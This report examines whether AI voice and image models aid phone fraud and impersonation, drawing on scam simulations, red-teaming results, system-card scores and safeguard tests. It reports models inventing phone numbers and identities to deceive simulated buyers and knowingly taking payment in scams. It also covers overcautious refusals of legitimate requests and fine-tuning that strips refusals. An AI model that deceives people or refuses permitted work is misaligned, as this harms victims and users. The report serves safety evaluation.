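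The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went ahead. Some models persuaded the buyer by inventing an identity. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. ViKing had also invented names and contact details, without being told to, when participants questioned it.

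The 61% may not measure willingness to commit fraud. The seller's instructions never mentioned a scam or said that the furniture wouldn't arrive, so a model could assume the sale was genuine. In most of the conversations that ended in payment and had readable reasoning, the model playing the seller showed no sign of recognizing a scam. But in 133 conversations it did recognize one and took the money anyway. Sometimes it reasoned that it personally intended to deliver the furniture, though it had no means of doing so.

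The simulated buyers also behaved in ways that people wouldn't. In one conversation, the model playing the seller, Meta's Muse, stopped and warned the buyer about this kind of scam. The buyer, also played by Muse, took the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions, ignored it and paid. Muse buyers interpreted warnings as hijacking attempts in 35 conversations. The buyers knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative.

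A study by the UK AI Security Institute seems to point the other way. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as advisers to a human fraudster planning a romance scam, an impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft. In 88.5% of responses, the model refused or gave nothing the fraudster could use directly. Only 5.6% contained ready-to-use material, though this rose to 22.5% for models modified to remove their safety training.

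The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of help. Mai and colleagues measured whether a model gives a criminal new knowledge or finished material. A free-furniture scam needs no special knowledge, only someone to answer messages all day, and Squire found that models will often do this. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The cost barrier that scam workers described in 2025 may be disappearing, although real targets would pay far less often than simulated buyers who all want the furniture.

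### The missing test

The studies differ so much in design that their success rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Victim | Medium | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Researchers who cooperated | Live voice | Completing the steps of a theft | 36% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 people playing a role | Phone calls | Persuading someone to disclose invented secrets | 52% |
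| Gressel and colleagues | 22 people who thought the AI was human | Text messages over a week | Persuading someone to install a harmless app | 46% (human partners 18%) |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | Email | Persuading someone to click a link | 11% |
| Badhe | Scripted bots | Text | Completing four stages of a scam | 43–74% |
| Yuan and colleagues | AI models | Text | Persuading a simulated victim | 4.1–5.4% |
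| Squire | AI models | Text | Getting a simulated buyer to pay in advance | 61% |

Only two of the seven used live speech, and their language models date from late 2023 and 2024. No published study appears to have tested a 2026 voice model in scam calls with human participants. Such a trial could follow ViKing's design, using invented secrets and giving participants a full explanation afterwards, and add trained human callers for comparison.

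A current model may well do better than ViKing did. Full-duplex models have addressed much of what participants complained about, including the silences and badly timed interruptions. They are also cheaper. ViKing's scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about 35 cents each, excluding the phone line. At OpenAI's list price, a GPT-Live-1 call of that length would cost about 9 cents, excluding any charges for delegated work. However, GPT-Live-1 might still refuse to make the call.

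Current models still have difficulty completing several tasks in one call. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed between 17% and 45% of simulated customer-service calls. Grok Voice did best, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live. Artificial Analysis measured rates of 87% to 95% for the same families of models, so the result depends on the test. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents completed 56% of calls with two requests but only 24% of calls with four. When the customer raised the next request, agents sometimes failed to carry out an action that had already been confirmed.

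The same weakness would hinder a fraudster who needs an assistant to operate a victim's bank account, but it matters less when the victim makes the payment. A scam caller also has an easier job than a customer-service agent in one way, because the caller chooses the subject and can keep returning to a single request.

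## What do developers test before they release a voice assistant?

Developers can test a voice model months before its release, and they can switch off its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. Outside researchers can rarely do either. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in 2024 are the first detailed public example for a speech-to-speech model, and its July 2026 account of GPT-Live shows what changed over two generations. Testers tried to get both models to take part in fraud, but the scores OpenAI published for the voice features are mostly about other risks.

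### Four phases of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries access to GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. The testers listed expertise in many fields, including finance, law, cybersecurity, persuasion and biometrics. They worked with successive versions of the model while OpenAI was still adding safeguards.

| Phase | Testers | Model's input | Model's output | Type of conversation |
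|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Longer conversations in real time |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app for the last.

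Testers can learn from a single exchange whether a model will agree to read out a threatening message, but they need a longer conversation to learn whether it keeps up a false identity when the listener becomes suspicious. Only the testers in phase 4 could hold such conversations in real time or show the model video. The video tests remain relevant because ChatGPT still uses the older-generation voice model for live video.

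OpenAI was still testing the API version when it published the card in August 2024, so the four phases provide more evidence about app users than about developers. Fang and colleagues used the API to build their scam agent two months later.

Testers covered "fraudulent behavior and impersonation" along with many other subjects, including violence, self-harm, misinformation, bias and copyright. Three of the other subjects cover ways a fraudster might profile a target: identifying people, revealing private information, and geolocation (working out where someone is). The card doesn't give the number of testers or conversations for each subject, so it's unclear how much testing fraud received.

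### From a tester's conversation to a score

A red teamer can show that a failure is possible but usually can't show how often it happens. To measure that, a developer needs a test it can repeat on every new version of the model.

If a tester gets an assistant to insist that it is calling from a bank's security department, the developer could write a rule for what counts as a failure, collect a few hundred variations on the conversation, and count the failures. OpenAI used human reviewers and autograders (software that marks a model's answers) to apply rules of this kind, checking, for example, whether the model had refused or broken a policy. It also replayed some of the testers' material in different voices to check that a safeguard didn't depend on who was speaking.

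OpenAI published scores for several voice risks: speaking in an unapproved voice, identifying a speaker, guessing a speaker's personal traits, and saying things aloud that its policies forbid in text. These did not include a separate score for fraud. The unapproved-voice test is the closest to a fraud test, but it checks only how the voice sounds, so it wouldn't catch an impersonator like Sergeant Mills who speaks in a preset voice.

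The GPT-4o System Card also uses the word "fraud" for a programming task in which the model had to build a relay for access to OpenAI's API. The task was part of a test of whether GPT-4o could acquire resources and copy itself without help. The model scored 0% over 100 trials, but this result has no bearing on telephone scams.

Two outside organizations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed GPT-4o, after OpenAI had released a version that produced only text. METR tested the model's ability to complete long tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and research. Apollo looked for signs of scheming, meaning an AI's attempts to get around human oversight. Four of Apollo's tasks required the model to exploit, maintain or create false beliefs in others, and Apollo rated GPT-4o weak at them. Scammers need that ability too, but those tasks are very different from a phone call.

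### Reading text tests aloud

OpenAI already had large collections of text questions for testing safety. To reuse them with GPT-4o, it converted each question to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system. The model answered in speech, and a grader marked a transcript of the answer. This let OpenAI compare the model's answers to written and spoken versions of the same question without recording thousands of people.

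Grading transcripts also let OpenAI keep using its existing text graders. It evaluated the audio directly only when the sound itself mattered, as in the tests for voice cloning.

OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. For example, Voice Engine can misread code, equations and other text that depends on layout, so an apparent mistake by GPT-4o may actually be Voice Engine's. This shouldn't matter much for fraud, since scams consist mostly of ordinary sentences.

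A more serious problem is that synthetic speech may not resemble the speech of real users. OpenAI checked for differences between speakers, using three of its own preset voices and 27 English voice samples from people in a wide range of countries, and found no variation in the model's safety behavior. But it warned that the tests might not reflect differences in intonation and emotion, background noise, or people talking over each other. Testers had seen some signs that noise, echoes and interruptions, which are all common on the telephone, weakened the model's safeguards, though OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal.

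Transcripts also leave out the sound of the answer, so a grader would give "Daniel" the same mark whether he was sobbing or calm.

Google has used the same conversion to measure capability. Its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* describes turning ComplexFuncBench, a written test of multi-step travel bookings, into audio. Synthetic speech is probably less of a problem there, because a customer booking a flight is less likely to be distressed.

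### Can the model change a listener's mind?

OpenAI measured persuasion separately, under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. For the voice test, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race about hypothetical party preferences. It compared audio clips made by GPT-4o to clips made by people, and conversations with GPT-4o to conversations between two people.

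In OpenAI's voice study, AI audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips, and AI conversations shifted it 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips). OpenAI rated the voice features low risk for persuasion. Text narrowly reached medium risk because the AI's writing was more persuasive than professional writers' work in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall. At the end of the voice study, participants heard clips supporting the opposite view, to limit any lasting influence.

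The comparison with people is valuable, but political persuasion is a poor proxy for fraud. People hold party preferences for years and have heard most of the arguments, whereas a scam victim has just learned of an emergency and has no time to check it. The effect also faded after a week, but that would not have protected Deborah Del Mastro, who wired the ransom the same day.

OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion, which it tracked in 2024 alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and biological and other weapons. By July 2026, according to the GPT-Live card, it tracked biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The card includes no persuasion study. This is a pity, because GPT-Live holds a much more natural conversation than GPT-4o did, and the 2024 result may not apply to it.

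### What the GPT-Live testers found

OpenAI started red teaming GPT-Live before giving the model any safety training, then ran two more rounds as it improved the safeguards. Starting this early gives a baseline. If a model never copies voices at that stage, the developer can spend its effort on other risks.

Staff and outside testers worked in several languages, but the card doesn't name the languages or give the number of testers or conversations. The subjects they tested included impersonation, speaker identification, "scams and manipulation", self-harm, emotional reliance, voices that sound like a child's, and audio disturbances.

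OpenAI's early tests found that the model needed more work in areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. In others, including voice cloning and impersonation, it was "policy-compliant by default", meaning it already behaved acceptably. The card doesn't mention scams or manipulation among its examples of either result, and it gives no other result for them. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it doesn't list all the problems it fixed or say how often testers still succeeded.

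The result for voice cloning is plausible. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI explained that GPT-Live is meant for conversation rather than voice impersonation and speaks in a fixed set of predefined voices. If the model learned to speak only in those voices, it may have had little tendency to copy others even before safety training. This would be an improvement on GPT-4o, which occasionally switched to a voice like the user's. But without the number of attempts, readers cannot distinguish a model that never copies a voice from one that does so once in a thousand conversations.

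The result for impersonation is harder to interpret, because the card doesn't explain what the policy allows. A language learner might reasonably ask ChatGPT to play a police officer, but a fraudster could make the same request while holding the phone up to a victim. The model would have little besides the conversation to tell the two apart. Testers could have found that GPT-Live won't imitate a celebrity and still have learned little about whether it would play a police officer such as Sergeant Mills.

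### What the GPT-Live scores measure

The GPT-Live card also contains two sets of scored tests. OpenAI built the first from recordings that users had agreed to share, after removing personal information, and focused on cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly. For the second, it generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech, much as it had done in 2024.

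None of the scores specifically covers fraud, scams, impersonation or voice cloning. The nearest categories are "illicit behavior" and "personal data". Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Category and test set | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior, real users | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Illicit behavior, synthetic | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
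| Personal data, real users | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Personal data, synthetic | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The improvement on illicit behavior is large, and it extends to the mini model, which served ChatGPT's free users at launch. The real-user results probably exaggerate it. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of requests, but on different ones, a test built entirely from the first model's failures will give that model a score of zero and make the second look excellent. OpenAI's selection was evidently less strict, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.74, but it would have skewed the results in the same direction. The synthetic set should have less of this problem because OpenAI chose difficult subjects rather than individual conversations, and the improvement there is at least as large.

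It is much less clear what these scores mean for fraud. The card doesn't include the share of illicit requests that involved scams. If that share was 3%, GPT-Live-1 could have failed all of them and still scored 0.97. The requests may also have been more openly criminal than a fraudster's would be. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused in Squire's marketplace experiment, where the instructions didn't mention a scam.

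OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its test sets, but one result allows a rough estimate for one category. On the real-user set, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88, and OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant. In a standard comparison of two percentages, a drop that large would be significant with about 270 or more requests per model, so this category probably had no more than a few hundred. If the illicit-behavior set had 200 requests, a score of 0.97 would mean six failures, and the true success rate on such requests could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

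Using real recordings should help with accents, emotion and noise, which the 2024 method handled badly. However, OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio and then generated the model's response, so GPT-Live may have received only the transcripts. If so, the test would have lost most of what distinguishes real speech from synthetic speech. The model did receive the synthetic requests as audio.

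OpenAI ran the scored tests with GPT-Live able to delegate to a stronger model, as it can in ChatGPT, so a safe answer may sometimes reflect the stronger model's training. OpenAI made both test sets deliberately difficult, so they were not meant to measure how often GPT-Live misbehaves in ordinary use.

The following table compares what OpenAI disclosed about the risks closest to telephone fraud.

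| Subject | GPT-4o card, August 2024 | GPT-Live card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved or copied voice | Tested, with scores | Red-teamed; "policy-compliant by default"; no score |
| Impersonation in general | Red-teamed; no separate score | Red-teamed; "policy-compliant by default"; no score |
| Fraud or scams | Red-teamed; no separate score | Red-teamed; no result or score |
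| Identifying a speaker | Tested, with scores | Red-teamed; no score |
| Persuasion by voice | Study with a human comparison | No study |

OpenAI published less about these risks in 2026 than in 2024, although it had a more capable voice model and probably better tests. It may have good reasons to keep its test conversations private, since they could help criminals, but it could still publish how many scam conversations testers attempted and how many the model completed.

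### Changes since the July card

The July card describes the version of GPT-Live that ChatGPT users received. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* announced the API version in September. Developers can use it in combinations that the July tests didn't cover, such as having GPT-Live answer a phone line while GPT-6 Astra or another company's model does the reasoning. In the card, OpenAI committed to reassessing its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. It made no similar commitment to reassess its fraud safeguards before connecting the models to phone lines.

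A fair test of the API version would also have to account for fraudulent developers whose instructions look legitimate, a problem that hardly arises in the app. A real bank and a fake one could give the assistant nearly identical instructions: introduce yourself as the bank's security department, explain that there is a problem with the account, and stay calm if the customer is upset. The two cases differ in who the developer is and where the money goes, and the model may have no information about either. Even thorough red teaming of the model alone can't solve this problem.

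The model has also changed. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers on November 19, after ChatGPT began using it in October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The July scores are for the earlier model, and even a small update can change how a model responds to the same request.

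When a voice assistant delegates work to a text model, that model's tests matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long, while the GPT-Live card is five. The Astra card covers attempts to get past the model's safeguards, with fixed prompts and over several turns, and includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The GPT-Live card has no section on such attempts or on outside evaluations.

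The two parts of the Astra card's section "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users" cover deception in coding work and with a broken search tool, rather than scams. Both concern the model's honesty towards its user. In a telephone fraud, the user is the criminal, and the model could be honest with him while lying to the victim.

Google's evaluation document describes three audio tests. Google ran the travel-booking test itself, and two outside companies, Artificial Analysis and Scale AI, ran the other two. A similar arrangement could make fraud tests easier to compare. An outside company could run the same scam conversations in the same way on each developer's model, using invented victims, and publish the results without releasing the conversations.

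Such a test would be especially useful for models that people can download. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* mentions one of these, PersonaPlex, which Nvidia released in January and built on Moshi, an early full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, its training may be the only safeguard left, and people can remove that too, as with the modified text models in the UK AI Security Institute's study.

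## Will an assistant identify a person or forge a document?

A fraudster can do little with a face or a voice without a name. With the name, they can find the person's address, phone number and family, details that make a false story believable. In the invented case, the fraudster has a picture of Ruth at a family dinner but doesn't yet know whom to call.

In 2024, two Harvard students linked Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes, a search engine for faces, and to some other tools. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the system automatically found a person's name, phone number and home address from their face. It also found the names of relatives. Silicon UK's *Harvard Students Use Meta Glasses To Dox People In Real-Time* describes how the students approached strangers on public transport and used this information to pretend to know them. Someone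 planning to call Ruth and pose as her grandson would want much the same details.

PimEyes did the face matching in that project, so a refusal by ChatGPT or Gemini wouldn't have stopped it. Refusals still matter because they keep the same ability out of apps that people already have on their phones.

### Naming a speaker

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to name someone from the sound of their voice. The model may still repeat a name that somebody says in the recording or identify the source of a famous quotation. For example, if a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model should answer "Abraham Lincoln", but it should refuse to name a celebrity who reads out an ordinary sentence. These exceptions do little harm to privacy because the user could get the same information from a transcript.

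OpenAI scored an early version of the model and the one it released in 2024 on both kinds of request.

| Correct behavior | Early model | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to name the speaker | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answer the question | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A model that refused everything would score 1.0 on the first row and 0 on the second. OpenAI raised both scores, so the training must have helped the model tell the two kinds of request apart, rather than just making it refuse more often. The deployed model still refused about one legitimate request in six and answered about one improper request in fifty. That balance seems sensible, because someone who is refused the source of a quotation can look up the words, while identifying a person to a stranger can't be undone.

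These scores measure whether the model answered when it should have, not whether it got the name right, so some of the improper answers may have been wrong guesses.

OpenAI published no speaker-identification score for GPT-Live. In the closest recent measurement, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether voice models would guess a speaker's personal traits, rather than their name. The test played the models real voice recordings without context and asked about five sensitive attributes, including income. The correct response was to refuse. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the time, Qwen3-Omni 0.26% and Mimo-Audio 0.13%.

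The guesses were sometimes better than chance. Gemini-3-Flash got the speaker's income category right 51.7% of the time, against a baseline of 33.3%. That accuracy is too low to reveal much about any one person, but it could help a criminal who has thousands of recordings and wants to call the wealthier people first.

GPT-4o did better on OpenAI's own test of trait guessing, where correct behavior rose from 0.60 in the early model to 0.84 at release. But OpenAI wanted the model to refuse only questions that a voice can't answer, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and accepted a cautious answer about an accent, while Wang and colleagues counted only refusals. The 44.7% doesn't contradict the 0.98 for naming speakers, because a model can refuse to name a stranger and still guess what they earn.

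Recognizing voices can also protect people. In another part of the benchmark, one person told the assistant a secret, and then either that person or an impostor asked for it. Gemini-3-Pro did best but still gave the secret to impostors about 36% of the time in English. Most open-source models were close to chance at deciding whom to tell. An assistant that Ruth shares with visitors would need to distinguish her voice from theirs, though it wouldn't need to know anybody's name. The test used recordings of 18 human speakers, and a cloned voice would presumably be harder to detect.

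### Naming a face

In 2023, GPT-4 could recognize prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from a photograph, but not people with few pictures online. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* contrasts GPT-4 with PimEyes and Clearview AI, which specialize in matching faces.

Before releasing the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, OpenAI added safety training and separate safeguards to make it refuse requests to identify people. It tested the model on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, to represent less public people, its own employees. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused more than 98% of the time and had 0% accuracy in naming people. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The 0% score therefore reflects the model's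 refusals and doesn't show that it failed to recognize the faces.

The employees' pictures are the part of the test relevant to fraud, but the 98% figure covers famous and private people together. In 2023 the model's lack of information about Ruth probably protected her at least as well as its training did. That protection is weaker when an assistant can search the web, because a picture often contains other clues, such as a school's name on a sweatshirt. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken, and found that it generally could not narrow the location beyond the city. More capable models may well do better.

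The refusals deprived blind people of help they wanted. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested an app based on GPT-4V. Users repeatedly asked it to describe the people around them and in their photographs. At one stage in 2023, the app blurred faces. OpenAI then worked on letting it describe faces without naming anyone. The company hoped to eventually let blind users identify people as sighted people do, but didn't yet know how to do this while protecting privacy.

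OpenAI kept the approach for GPT-4o in 2024, when it reported finding no risks from images beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. ChatGPT has also applied the rule too broadly. One user asked who appeared in a well-known religious artwork, and ChatGPT replied that it wouldn't identify real people in images, "including religious or historical figures", according to the *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a collection of complaints on OpenAI's forum. A single complaint can't show how common such refusals are. OpenAI's 2023 scores also don't apply to Gemini, Grok or the current ChatGPT, each of which would need its own test.

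### Camera glasses

In February 2026, The New York Times revealed an internal Meta memo about adding face recognition to the company's glasses. The feature, Name Tag, would let wearers identify people in view and ask Meta's AI assistant about them. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes two versions that engineers reportedly considered. One would recognize only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram, which would make it far more useful to a fraudster trying to identify strangers.

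More than 70 advocacy organizations urged Meta to abandon face recognition for its smart glasses. Then, on June 4, Mehrotra and Cameron (2026) reported in WIRED (*Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*) that an app on millions of phones already contained code for it. The code would have converted each face into a biometric signature, compared that signature with a database on the user's phone, and stored pictures of faces it didn't recognize.

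Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) reports that a security researcher reviewed the facial recognition code and found that it wasn't running or sending biometric data to Meta. Meta told Engadget that it had shipped nothing to consumers, had made no final decision and was not building a central face database. It removed the code within days. In *VICTORY*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) presented the removal as a response to public pressure.

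Meta's promise about a central database doesn't settle where face profiles would come from. A system that matches faces on each phone still needs them, and Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had created any. The company also remains interested in the technology. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reported on a newly published patent for a system that would recognize people and assemble video highlights of an evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence of a coming product.

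Bystanders may not know when Meta's smart glasses are analyzing them. In *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*, Kimery (2026) reported in September that the assistant can use the camera without turning on the light that signals recording. This matters most for deception in person, because a telephone fraudster can usually work from pictures that people have posted themselves.

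Meta also uses face recognition against fraud. It stopped using the technology to tag people in Facebook photos in 2021, then brought it back in 2024 to find scam advertisements that misuse people's faces.

### Forged documents

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested whether image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Nano-Banana, can produce convincing identity documents. The models could imitate the general look of a document but failed to reproduce its structural and forensic details. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that would survive a forensic examination.

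This is more reassuring for a bank than for Ruth. A bank can check, for example, whether the machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport match the rest of the page. Ruth has probably never seen a real court receipt, so she can only judge one by its general look.

The result may also be out of date. Vinogradov's study dates from January 2026, and in April OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which it describes as much better at fine detail and dense text, both of which are common in documents.

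Vinogradov measured realism, not how often commercial services refuse to make documents. At least some generators will make documents of some kind. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces AIGDoc, a collection of document images for research on detecting AI-generated ones. Its creators used generative AI tools to make images for it, removed sensitive personal information, and prohibit using the collection to make deceptive documents. But a generator that will make a harmless form might still refuse to make a driving licence.

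OpenAI checks requests to Images 2.0 at three points. Classifiers can block the written request before it reaches the image model. A separate AI model then checks the text and any pictures the user supplied, and it checks the finished image before the user sees it. The last check is the most relevant to forgery because an innocent-sounding request can still produce an image that plainly imitates an official document.

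OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes tests of the model's safeguards using prompts designed to produce prohibited images. An AI grader judged which images broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of those the safeguards caught. In thinking mode, the model reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
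| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Rule-breaking images caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Rule-breaking images missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Prohibited images got through at almost the same rate in both modes, although the checks caught a smaller share of them in thinking mode. OpenAI trained that mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so fewer prohibited images reached the checks, and those that did were presumably harder to recognize.

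A determined user can also try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, someone making 80 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one prohibited image. In practice, the chance would vary greatly with the request, and a provider can close an account after repeated violations. OpenAI describes suspending accounts over biological misuse but doesn't mention doing so for forgery.

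It is unclear how far these figures apply to documents. OpenAI combined the results for all its policy categories, giving violence and sexual content as examples, and published no separate result for identity cards, receipts or screenshots. The new risks it discusses are deepfakes of real people, places and events. Anywhere from none to all of the 27 images that got through in standard mode could be forged documents.

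Rules for documents are also hard to write. A provider could ban realistic identity cards without inconveniencing many honest people. Receipts and screenshots are harder, because small businesses make receipts every day and designers regularly mock up screenshots of apps that don't exist yet. The picture Ruth receives is fraudulent because no court issued it, and an image classifier cannot detect that. Forgers could make such a receipt with ordinary editing software long before image generators existed, so even refusing every such request would mainly slow them down.

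Organizations that verify documents can look for signs of forgery themselves. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents and ways to detect them, cites the FantasyID dataset and a contest, the DeepID challenge, both for detecting manipulated documents. OpenAI also adds provenance metadata and a hidden watermark to its images. These measures help a bank with the right software much more than they help someone looking at a picture in a messaging app.

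### A real person's face on video

ChatGPT's voice modes respond with audio, not video. The other main voice products appear to have the same limit, including those that accept images or video.

A fraudster who wants to impersonate a real person on a video call would therefore need separate face-swapping software, which replaces the face in a camera feed as the user moves and talks. The criminals in the Arup fraud created fake colleagues with some video tool of this general kind. An assistant could still suggest what the fraudster should say on the call.

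A fraudster might not need a live call, because a short recorded clip of "Daniel" at a police station could serve the same purpose as the picture of the receipt. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are more relevant to this risk than voice assistants. After Sora 2's release in 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he complained. In October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about protecting voices and likenesses. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), Sora would no longer let users create videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices.

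OpenAI published a fuller account of its Sora 2 safeguards in March 2026. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that they included controls on the use of a person's likeness, filters for harmful content and audio, and visible and invisible marks on every video.

Cranston had a union and an agency to take up his complaint, and millions of people would recognize his face. Daniel has neither, so a block on celebrities wouldn't protect him. Requiring consent for every real face could, but only if the app can tell that an uploaded picture shows a real person and that the person giving consent is the one in the picture.

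## Do refusals hold when the request is spoken?

Many voice models learned what to refuse from written examples. Such a model might refuse a typed request for a fake bank call script but write it when someone asks aloud. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In one large test, models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but in another, several downloadable models behaved noticeably worse when people spoke.

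### Why speech might weaken a refusal

Many speech models consist of a text model with an attached audio encoder, which turns sound into numerical input the text model can use. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), these models inherit their refusals from safety training on text, with little reinforcement from audio examples. This is a risk because a spoken sentence and a written one have different effects inside the model. As *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes, speech models answer questions less accurately when the questions are spoken than when they are written.

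*SARSteer* (2025) reports a related difference in Qwen2-Audio, an older open model. The study looked for patterns of internal activity that could be strengthened to make the model refuse. It found a usable pattern with written questions, but the patterns from spoken questions were little better than noise.

Unlike text, speech also varies with accent and background noise, and any of these variations could move the input further from the examples the model learned to refuse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* shows that further training on harmless material can suppress refusals while leaving the audio encoder unchanged. Someone who adapts a downloaded model for an honest purpose could therefore make it less safe by accident.

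### GPT-4o in text and audio

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's answers to written and spoken requests in 2024, using two collections of questions. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison: safe responses | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Main comparison: avoiding needless refusals | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Fuller results: safe responses | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fuller results: avoiding needless refusals | 0.89 | 0.91 |
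| Fuller results: safe responses on non-violent crime | 0.97 | 1.00 |

OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to audio. In the main comparison, unsafe responses rose from about 5% in text to 7% in audio, and the model needlessly refused almost one in five harmless requests in both. The fuller results show no decline in audio, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Fraud would most naturally fall under non-violent crime, but the system card doesn't list what that category includes.

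Like most of OpenAI's 2024 scores, these are based on synthetic questions and transcripts of the answers, so they don't measure the assistant's tone or any sound effects it produces, such as a police radio behind a caller who says he has been arrested.

The scores for needless refusals have a similar gap, because a written question converted to speech has no background sound. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested 12 audio models on speech that seems dangerous alone but harmless once the listener notices the background sound. An example would be someone shouting threats over the noise of a video game.

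### Real voices in five languages

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedVox, a test built from recordings of real people. Fifty-two researchers from seven institutions volunteered to record requests in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish. The requests were based on existing written collections covering crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content, self-harm, and stereotypes about social groups.

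For each spoken item, a volunteer read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up. For example, a volunteer might say they wanted to open an illegal gambling parlour and type a request for advice. For comparison, the models also received the full request in writing, either alone or with six seconds of silence or background noise.

Recordings like these are rare, partly because people dislike making them. Most of the volunteers felt more responsible for harmful words they spoke than for those they wrote, and only half let the team publish their recordings. The results below come from the published recordings, which include 26 voices and 3,414 items.

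GPT-5.5 graded the answers. An answer is "borderline" if its harm depends on the context, and "harmless by accident" if the model misunderstood the request and answered a different one.

| Model | Harmful | Borderline | Harmless by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
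| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% |

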